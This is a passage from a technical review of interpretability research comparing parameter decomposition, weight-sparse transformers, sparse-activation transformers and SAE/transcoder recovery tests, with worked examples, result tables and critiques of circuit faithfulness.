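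Rank one is only a rough measure of simplicity, since a single rank-one part can combine two unrelated computations. The researchers therefore penalise parts that are needed for many inputs. If a part is needed at n positions, the extra penalty is proportional to n log₂(1 + n). This expression is 25.4 for one part needed at eight positions but totals 18.6 for two parts each needed at four, so training favours putting the two computations in separate parts.

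### Two ways to split an identity matrix

The identity matrix returns its input unchanged. In two dimensions, we can split it along the axes or along the diagonals (semicolons separate the rows):

axis split: [1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

diagonal split: [1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

Both splits have the right sum, and both use two rank-one parts. They differ in how many parts each input needs:

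| Input | Outputs of the two parts, axis split | Outputs of the two parts, diagonal split |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 1) and (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |

If all inputs lie on the axes, the axis split needs one part per input, while the diagonal split needs two. The decomposition is identifiable for these inputs because no other pair of rank-one parts does as well as the axis split. A part is unnecessary for an input only if its read direction is perpendicular to that input, so one part must read only the first coordinate and the other only the second. Since the parts must add up to the original weights, this also determines what each part writes. For the same reason, the diagonal split is uniquely best if all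 inputs lie on the diagonals.

If inputs point in all directions, almost every input needs both parts under any split. The requirements therefore don't favour one split over another, even with more data of the same kind.

Adding parts doesn't help either. Suppose that inputs lie on the axes and also along (1, 1). An SAE could gain from a separate direction for the combination, as in the example of questions about money. Here, we could add the part [½ ½; ½ ½], which gives the correct output for (1, 1) by itself, and its negative, which keeps the sum of the parts correct. But if the adversary also switches on the part that reads the first coordinate, the output for (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), so the extra part violates the requirements.

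One of the 2025 toy models was a case like this. It squeezed five features into two coordinates, passed them through an identity matrix and then recovered them. Bushnaq and colleagues found five parts in the first matrix that matched the five features almost perfectly. They also found two parts that summed to the identity matrix but didn't have to align with any particular axes. Because the features pointed in five directions, at least three of them need both parts, however the identity matrix is split in two. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, call the individual values of such parts meaningless because only their sum matters. The ambiguity is harmless if researchers treat the two parts as one unit.

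Another toy model computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Even for a model this simple, two versions of the method gave different answers. The original split the output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the 2025 version found a single 50-dimensional block. The researchers had not known which answer to expect, but they concluded that the original result was wrong because the setting for the number of active parts was poorly chosen. This is plausible, since the newer decomposition reproduced the neurons' contributions more closely.

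### Results on a four-layer model

The language model has four layers, a residual stream with 768 coordinates, and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and neuron-layer matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 parts had non-negligible average importance, and the model needed 205 of them at a typical token position.

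All the parts together predicted text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 compared with 2.71. Using only the parts needed at each position raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The needed parts therefore leave out a noticeable amount of what the model learned.

The decomposition also only partly satisfies the strictest requirement. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 when the adversary searched for 20 steps and 40.2 when it searched for 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts therefore change the output drastically.

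Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. Many unused parts may each have a tiny effect, and these effects normally cancel out. An adversary could remove only the parts with negative effects, creating a large total effect that would almost never arise otherwise. To limit this, they make the adversary in their evaluation use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. They can't say how much robustness is enough, but they believe that a better decomposition would be substantially more robust.

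Many parts were still easy to interpret, including parts of attention layers. One query part and one key part together direct attention to recent tokens, and both extend across several heads. Removing this query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. Analyzing each head as a unit would have divided this computation among several heads.

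### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few active latents. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, at the same level of sparsity, replacing all four neuron layers with transcoders harmed the model's performance more than using only the needed parts did.

This comparison favoured the parts, because the researchers trained them to preserve the model's final output but trained the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, the advantage disappeared. In one setting, good transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and the parts by 0.42.

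However, these transcoders depended heavily on the setting they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. When the researchers tested each kind in the other's setting, transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5, while the parts raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting. This is better evidence for the parts than the original comparison, because a correct account of a layer should work whether or not researchers have replaced the other layers.

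The parts also appear to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. When the researchers increased the number of available parts from half the original to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

In a second test, the researchers matched write directions between smaller and larger decompositions. They found that 57.0% of latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of parts. The low figure for parts is hard to interpret because parts from separate decompositions are generally not very similar. The steady number of parts in use is stronger evidence, although it doesn't show that each decomposition found the same parts.

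### A circuit for one pronoun

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched for the smallest set that preserved the prediction when an adversary tampered with the others. The set they found had 150 parts.

The two strongest paths through this circuit make sense. In the first, attention in the last layer carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". The second responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. When the researchers removed one part of the first path from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his".

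They then repeated the search without the adversary and found a circuit with just six parts, which followed the same two paths almost exactly. It gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did, and it also worked for "The lady lost". But when an adversary chose which other parts to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six parts don't suppress the computations that favour other words.

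This result suggests that the small circuits researchers have found in GPT-2 may omit most of what determines an answer in the full model, even if they reproduce that answer with everything else switched off. Testing circuits against an adversary would eliminate many that pass the usual test.

The larger circuit isn't complete either, since the adversary could still lower the probability of "her" to 0.443. Its size depends on how strongly the search penalises each part. For "The prince lost", the researchers used a weaker penalty and found 160 parts, so the sizes of the two circuits aren't directly comparable. Of the 150 parts in the "princess" circuit, 95 appeared at the same position in the "prince" circuit. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

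### Editing one part by hand

If a part has a clear function, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one neuron-layer matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced the write direction of one of these parts with a direction that strongly favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

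For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. With ten examples, LoRA achieved a better balance between the intended effect and side effects on nearby text, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both kinds of text. They had used the emoticon part to find these examples, so the LoRA baseline also depended on the decomposition.

The researchers call the case cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few highly specific parts. As with ROME, the new output is weak evidence that the part originally performed the task. The edit's selectivity is more informative because it depends on the read direction, which the researchers left unchanged.

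### Agreement between seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the model with five different seeds. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

| What they compared | Average similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Write directions of parts | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Read directions of parts | 0.52 | 0.13 |
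| Whole parts | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of parts | 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | – |

The similarity of two whole parts is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions, so it is lower than either. But even the separate directions have similarities of only about 0.5, well below Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7 for SAE latents.

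Arbitrary splits like those of the identity matrix could cause some of this disagreement. If they caused most of it, grouping the parts that work together should have greatly increased the similarity, but it reached only 0.32. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers had not carefully tuned their grouping method.

Transcoders trained in the usual way agreed much more. They are trained to reproduce each layer's full output, including details that don't affect the model's predictions, so they have more to match. As with SAEs, agreement doesn't show that their latents are the units the model uses.

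Goodfire argues in its non-technical explainer that parts meeting the requirements are real computational structure. In the technical paper, Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious. They doubt that there is one correct decomposition and suggest that there may be a whole space of equally faithful ones. The seed results are compatible with this, but we would also expect them if training often stopped short of the best solution.

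### Decomposing only what two prompts use

Vigouroux and Sharkey made the problem smaller by decomposing only the computations needed for chosen inputs. They left the rest of each weight matrix as one large remainder. During training, an adversary can remove any fraction of this remainder on the chosen inputs, so the parts must handle those inputs by themselves. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place, and training penalises parts that the model needs to process that text. Without ordinary text in training, the parts could contain arbitrary weights in directions that the chosen inputs never use.

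The researchers applied this method to the same four-layer model using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually continue with "np" and "pd". The results of two runs with different seeds agreed strongly, especially on read directions, but agreed less on write directions in the query and key matrices. The researchers suggest that queries and keys can change together without affecting which tokens attend to each other, as with the weight symmetries within an attention head.

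They also decomposed each prompt separately. Of the 77 parts from the joint decomposition, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate decompositions. Eighteen matched only in the numpy one, 19 only in the pandas one, and 32 in both.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle the doubts about the full decomposition. The two prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so they produce only five different activations at the input to any matrix. With so few inputs, decompositions from different seeds can differ in fewer ways. The parts are also coarser than those of the full decomposition, which uses 1,708 parts on the same prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that their method can merge separate mechanisms that always act together on the chosen inputs.

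A stricter test used a 12-layer model. The researchers chose two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the parts for this swap, so the result supports the claim that the parts capture real connections between these inputs and outputs.

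### Ambiguity under the four requirements

The requirements rule out lookup tables and many circuits that work only in isolation. In the identity-matrix example, they also leave only one possible split if the inputs favour one. Rotating the residual stream adds no further ambiguity, because the read and write directions rotate with it.

Redundancy remains a problem. Suppose that two attention layers can each supply the right answer. If we label either one as needed and keep it, the answer survives any change to the other. Both choices meet the strict requirement, and the preference for few parts pushes training toward keeping only one. The decomposition then contains one mechanism and no sign of the other. The separate groups of neurons that Yavuz found in larger models could raise the same problem.

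Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model they had trained to copy a number in each of two attention layers. The decomposition missed many of the parts involved. They also decomposed the four-layer model's handling of CSS, a language for styling web pages, and found preliminary evidence of missing mechanisms. They found no such evidence for the numpy and pandas prompts in the 12-layer model, but their test works for only a small fraction of parts. A requirement to include every mechanism that could produce the answer might remove this ambiguity, but current methods lack one.

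Computations that always occur together are also hard to separate. In the discussion of the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the method would struggle with many circuits in one layer that were all active on every token. The method can find parts used on nearly every token, such as those that direct attention to recent tokens, but the data may not determine how to divide a group of them.

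The training objective also requires the researchers to choose how strongly to penalise each needed part, how to measure simplicity and how thoroughly the adversary should search. They set the penalty on frequently needed parts largely by trial and error and say they have no reason to think their measures of simplicity are optimal. Some parts still seem to combine unrelated functions. One in the "princess" circuit responds to female names but also to various other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

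### The distance to current models

When Vigouroux and Sharkey published their work, the four-layer model was the largest that anyone had fully decomposed. Llama 3 8B has about 120 times as many parameters, and Llama-2 70B about 1,000 times as many. The 12-layer model is similar in size to GPT-2 small, which is also tiny by current standards, and the researchers decomposed only the 12-layer model's response to two prompts.

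The forum post describes the approach as more or less ready for models that people care about, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, treats its scalability as an open question. The approach takes substantial resources even for a small model. Going by its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

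Targeted decomposition takes less computation. For CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey needed only about 7% of what the full decomposition had used. But decomposing a model on chosen inputs can't show that it lacks a mechanism that only other inputs would activate. To show that, researchers would need a far more complete decomposition of a far larger model.

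## Sparse and dense transformers compared at equal loss

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the tangled weights of an ordinarily trained model. The alternative is to train a transformer whose weights or neurons are simple enough to read. This usually makes the model worse at predicting text, and a worse model may look simpler only because it has learned less. The fairest comparisons are therefore between sparse and dense models with about the same loss.

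### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started from a dense model and, over the first half of training, reduced the number of entries they kept. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the model.

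The sparsity constraint removes one ambiguity of dense models. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what a dense model computes, but almost any rotation would fill a sparse matrix with nonzero entries, just as a rotation turned the toy model's vector (2, 0) into (1.41, 1.41). In a weight-sparse model, the computation therefore determines the channels, except for their order and signs.

The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the next token must be one of two options. In one, a variable name should be followed by ".add" if the variable is a set and by "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86 for the right token. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes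 to a stream channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The search learns which nodes to keep and fixes the rest at their average value over the training text.

At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on ordinary code. Deleting only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely harmed the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

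The main measure of size is the number of edges, but the search removes only nodes. If a circuit has ten channels feeding ten neurons, it has 100 edges in a dense layer but only ten in a sparse layer where each neuron takes input from one of the channels. The dense circuit therefore counts as ten times larger, even though both have the same nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that removing edges directly would be better, and doing so might shrink the dense circuits considerably. The edge count is still a reasonable measure of readability, because a person has to follow every connection.

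The choice of nodes also put the dense model at a disadvantage, because its circuits had to consist of raw neurons and channels, even though its residual stream channels are arbitrary axes. Arora and colleagues showed for subject-verb agreement that the size of a dense circuit depends heavily on the units and scoring method used.

### The string-closing circuit

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with one, and likewise for double quotes. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also describes for a general audience:

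1. The vector for the opening token marks a single quote on one stream channel and a double quote on another.
2. Two neurons in the first neuron layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
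4. A positive value raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

The distance between the quotes hardly matters because the head almost completely ignores the text of the string. For example, if the query times the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at ten other tokens, the opening quote receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 98% of the attention.

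Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without knowing the task in advance. But some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code, so the description is complete only for this task.

The other circuits were harder to isolate. Another sparse model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. The researchers predicted that the model would get a long nested list wrong, and it did, even without any pruning. Dense models of similar ability also got such lists wrong. The explanation correctly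 predicted errors on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is strong evidence for it.

A second attention layer in the bracket circuit repeated much of the counting, so the researchers removed it by hand and rescaled the remaining signal to compensate. They checked that the two signals were nearly interchangeable. This duplication shows that sparse weights don't prevent a model from computing the same thing twice.

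### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The pruning procedure can find a readable circuit that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on short stories, counting nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, so their advantage isn't just a result of counting edges. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one.

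Drori then tested the procedure on a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to produce "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can build a new computation from parts that do something else in the full model.

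The clearest evidence on uniqueness comes from prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", which should continue with "her". The two people had opposite genders in every prompt used for pruning, so a circuit could choose the pronoun from the gender of the first name or from the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different seeds and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough. Many of them failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, which means they had used the second name. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first.

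Adding prompts with two names of the same gender would remove this ambiguity by distinguishing the two rules, but other problems would remain. In one circuit, a node separated questions from statements, although its activation in the full model did not distinguish them. In another, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while in the full model it focused on the name. Checking that each node behaves the same way before and after pruning would expose these errors, but the usual measures of size and accuracy don't.

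Drori set the removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may produce more faithful circuits. But they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes take values from randomly chosen text. Commenting on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition recommended letting an adversary choose which of the removed nodes to restore. The six-part circuit for "The princess lost" failed this test. Nobody has yet shown that sparse models keep their advantage in circuit size under such a test.

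### Cost and scale

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying large, dense matrices, so they gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement but doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable.

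Within that range, making a model wider without changing its number of nonzero weights improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* defends the method as a simple way to be sure that units interact sparsely, without the many small interfering weights of a dense model, but calls the expense of training "a terrible cost".

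### Bridges to a dense model

Because of this cost, Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with a series of bridges to an existing dense model, one before each attention layer and each neuron layer. A bridge consists of an encoder f and a decoder g, which translate between the two residual streams:

f(h_dense) ≈ h_sparse

g(h_sparse) ≈ h_dense

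Training reduces the errors in both translations. It also uses hybrid models, which start with the early layers of one model, pass through a single bridge and finish with the later layers of the other. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges to bring the hybrids' predictions closer to the dense model's.

The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and translating the change into the dense one. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote and moved the quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, they used a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", although the effect was weaker.

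These results show that the bridges can find directions the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes the quote type in the same steps as the sparse one. The hybrid training requires each model to continue from the other's translated activations, but different computations inside a layer could satisfy this.

Some evidence suggests that making a model sparse changes its mechanisms. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes an existing model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only about 40% to 50%, which the paper interprets as a reorganisation of the computation. Such a reorganisation is acceptable if the aim is a more readable model, but it is a problem for explaining the original one.

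### A post-hoc tool for the dense side

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, gave the dense model a tool of its own. They approximated each weight matrix of GPT-2 small by the product of two matrices with many zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates, so researchers can trace and remove it like a neuron in a sparse model. Replacing all 48 matrices in the attention and neuron layers gave a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries on more text then reduced the loss to 3.44. A sparse transformer trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.77 million, reached 3.45.

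When the two models were matched on both loss and number of nonzero weights, they needed similar numbers of edges to compare numbers and to choose gendered pronouns. On the other two tasks, completing Python documentation and identifying indirect objects, removing the circuits from the model trained to be sparse barely affected its performance or even improved it, while removing them from the converted GPT-2 reduced performance, as expected. The sparse model may have been too weak at these tasks for removing the circuits to make it much worse.

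The conversion used less than 1% as much text as the sparse training, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on. It also adjusted the entries, so the converted model is no longer exactly GPT-2.

Yan and colleagues' results suggest that part of the 16-fold difference comes from not giving the dense model a suitable set of units. They don't refute Gao and colleagues, whose sparsest models have far fewer nonzero weights. Only about 68% of the weights in Yan and colleagues' sparse model were zero, and its activations had no sparsity limit. A matrix can also have many approximate sparse factorisations, and matching the model's loss isn't enough to identify a single one.

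### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They sampled nonzero weights from the neuron layers of four models, set each weight to zero, and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most.

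They showed these places to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with eight tokens of context on each side. Gemini wrote 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each a small Python function f that returns true or false for any position in a text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the best function checked only whether the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a function, let D be the increase in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Let D₁ be the increase that remains when the weight is restored only where f is true, and D₂ the increase that remains when it is restored only where f is false. Then

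recovery = 1 − D₁/D

inverse = 1 − D₂/D

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it where f is true leaves an increase of 0.00004, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00034, so the inverse is 0.15 and the score is 0.85. The weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes functions that are nearly always true. A function that picked half the positions at random would score about 0.5.

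If a language model writes 100 descriptions, one may fit by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the best one on text that had not been used to choose it. In the strictest version, they used ten new text samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
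| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models' pass rates were more than half that of Drori's sparse model on the original text, but less than a sixth of it in the strictest test. Real differences between weights, which persisted across the ten samples, accounted for 85% to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia.

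The four models differ in training text as well as sparsity. Gao and colleagues' model was trained on Python, Drori's two models on children's stories, and Pythia on a broad mixture of text. The comparison between Drori's models is the most informative because they were trained on the same text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say they have the same architecture, although Drori's post lists a dense model with 128 stream channels and sparse ones with at least 1,024. The study did not match the two models by loss.

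The dense model could use only its raw weights, which is a severe restriction because one end of each weight lies on an arbitrary axis of the residual stream. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim expect individual weights in dense models to be hard to read and suggest applying their method to a better set of parts. Running it on the parts from parameter decomposition would make the comparison stronger and show whether the 1.5% figure reflects the dense model or the units chosen to describe it.

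Using a different language model to write the descriptions also changed the absolute percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. How much context a description can use matters too. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function describing it could check only the current token. It scored 0.83 when the function could look back up to eight tokens, because whether a quote opens or closes a string depends on what came before.

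Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short Python function can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. A weight that passes may not have a unique description, because the method keeps the best of 100 candidates without checking how many others would also pass. Two descriptions that select nearly the same positions in one kind of text are only rewordings of each other there, but they could select different positions in another kind. The method also establishes only when a weight matters, and two weights that both matter at "import" could have opposite effects on the next word.

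### Limiting the number of active neurons

The third experiment leaves the weights dense and restricts the activations. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models with five layers and 256 stream coordinates on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. All three also worked on *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A language model with known units allows a more direct test of whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers a model's features.

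In their main model, each neuron layer computes

output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

It has 8,192 neurons, but TopK keeps the eight largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The attention layers are ordinary.

The researchers measured readability with the AutoInterp score, which comes from the same kind of test used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used each description to pick out from a set of 20 texts the ones that activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

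| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model is more readable than the dense model with the same loss, so the difference isn't merely due to worse text prediction. It needs eight times as many neurons per layer to reach that loss, but the comparison at equal width shows that the extra neurons explain only a small part of the difference.

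The cost of this kind of sparsity appears modest at this scale. Across 35 models, the researchers fitted the loss to

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256 and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same. It is unclear whether this would hold for much larger models or more varied text.

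This comparison again used the dense models' raw neurons. Korznikov and colleagues did not train an SAE or transcoder on the dense model and score its latents on the same test. Fully trained SAEs on Gemma scored about 0.90 on a similar test, so a post-hoc tool might remove most of the difference. A high score wouldn't prove that the tool had found the right features, because SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can also score well.

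The sparse model's circuits were small. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons reproduced about 96% of the full model's probability of "eat" with all other neurons set to zero. Across 16 such prompts, 15 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reached 95%, and the median size was 12. The researchers did not report circuit sizes for the dense model with the same loss, so this is evidence that the sparse model's circuits are compact, but not that they are smaller than the dense model's.

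They aren't always unique either. For a sentence that should end in "mirror", three neurons alone reproduced 96% of the probability. But when the researchers removed those three from the full model, 90.5% of the probability remained. Other neurons could evidently support the same answer, just as more than one part was sufficient in the tiny logic network.

### Using known neurons as an answer key

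The neurons are better defined than in most models. In an ordinary ReLU layer, the order of the neurons and the scale of each one are arbitrary. Here, rescaling one neuron could move it into or out of the top eight, so only the order and a single scale shared by all the neurons are arbitrary.

Korznikov and colleagues used the neurons in a middle layer to test two post-hoc methods. They trained an SAE to reconstruct the layer's output and a transcoder to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the correct numbers for this layer. For each method, they then found the learned direction most similar to the vector each neuron writes to the residual stream, and averaged the cosine similarities.

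The average was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder, where a perfect method would score 1. Random directions spread evenly over the 256 dimensions would score about 0.24, because the test chooses the best match among 8,192 directions. The SAE therefore did better than random directions but was far from recovering the neurons.

The SAE failed here even though its central assumption was true. Every output was a sparse sum of directions from a fixed list, and the SAE had enough latents for all of them. It also reconstructed the outputs well, with an error of about 4% of their variation. As in the example of one vector with four exact codes, a sparse reconstruction can be good without using the right directions.

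The transcoder had more information than the SAE because it received the layer's input. That input can distinguish two neurons that are active in different situations, even if their combined outputs look alike. So at least part of the SAE's ambiguity disappears under the stricter criterion of reproducing the layer's computation instead of only its output.

However, the test also favoured the transcoder, because the layer has the same form and a transcoder with the right weights could copy it exactly. An SAE might be unable to do so even with the right dictionary, because its simple encoder would have to identify which eight neurons were active from their sum. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also did better with four or 16 active latents and with two other ways of limiting them, when it could no longer match the layer exactly. With four active latents, the transcoder scored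 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378. These versions are still similar to the layer, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to an ordinary dense model.

Even under these conditions, the transcoder's average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder could have recovered some neurons almost exactly and missed others. In a real model, nobody would know the right number of latents.

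All 35 models started from the same random seed, so the experiment can't show whether a Sparse Transformer trained from a different seed would learn the same neurons. The neurons identify the units of computation in one trained model, but another model with the same loss might divide the task differently.

### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the known neurons to observe how polysemantic neurons can arise. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. The dense layer had no limit on how many of its neurons could be active, and it was trained only to match the sparse layer's outputs. Its error was about 8% of the variation in those outputs.

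For each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged each dense neuron's activation over the tokens where that sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total activation. In the reverse comparison, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse ones, which responded to the words "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

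The weights showed the same pattern. For each dense neuron, the researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons associated with it, counting stronger associations more heavily. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the associations. The dense neurons were therefore approximate mixtures of sparse ones, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

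This shows that compression can produce superposition in a layer that processes real language. It doesn't show that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because this dense layer, unlike ordinary ones, learned from a sparse teacher. The experiment does give interpretability researchers a dense layer with a known sparse counterpart, which they have lacked. They could train SAEs and transcoders on the dense layer and check whether these methods recover the original 8,192 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues don't report such a test, and their recovery scores come only from the layer that was already sparse.

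## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to route its output through named concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, chose the concepts for Steerling-8B before training it, whereas a sparse transformer's neurons are named only when someone examines them after training. The company compiled a list of 33,732 concepts, labelled its training text with them, and trained the eight-billion-parameter model to express its predictions in terms of those concepts. It released the weights in February 2026, and its researchers, Madsen and colleagues, published a full technical report that summer, with the latest version in August. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results because its platform, announced in *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), runs on the model.

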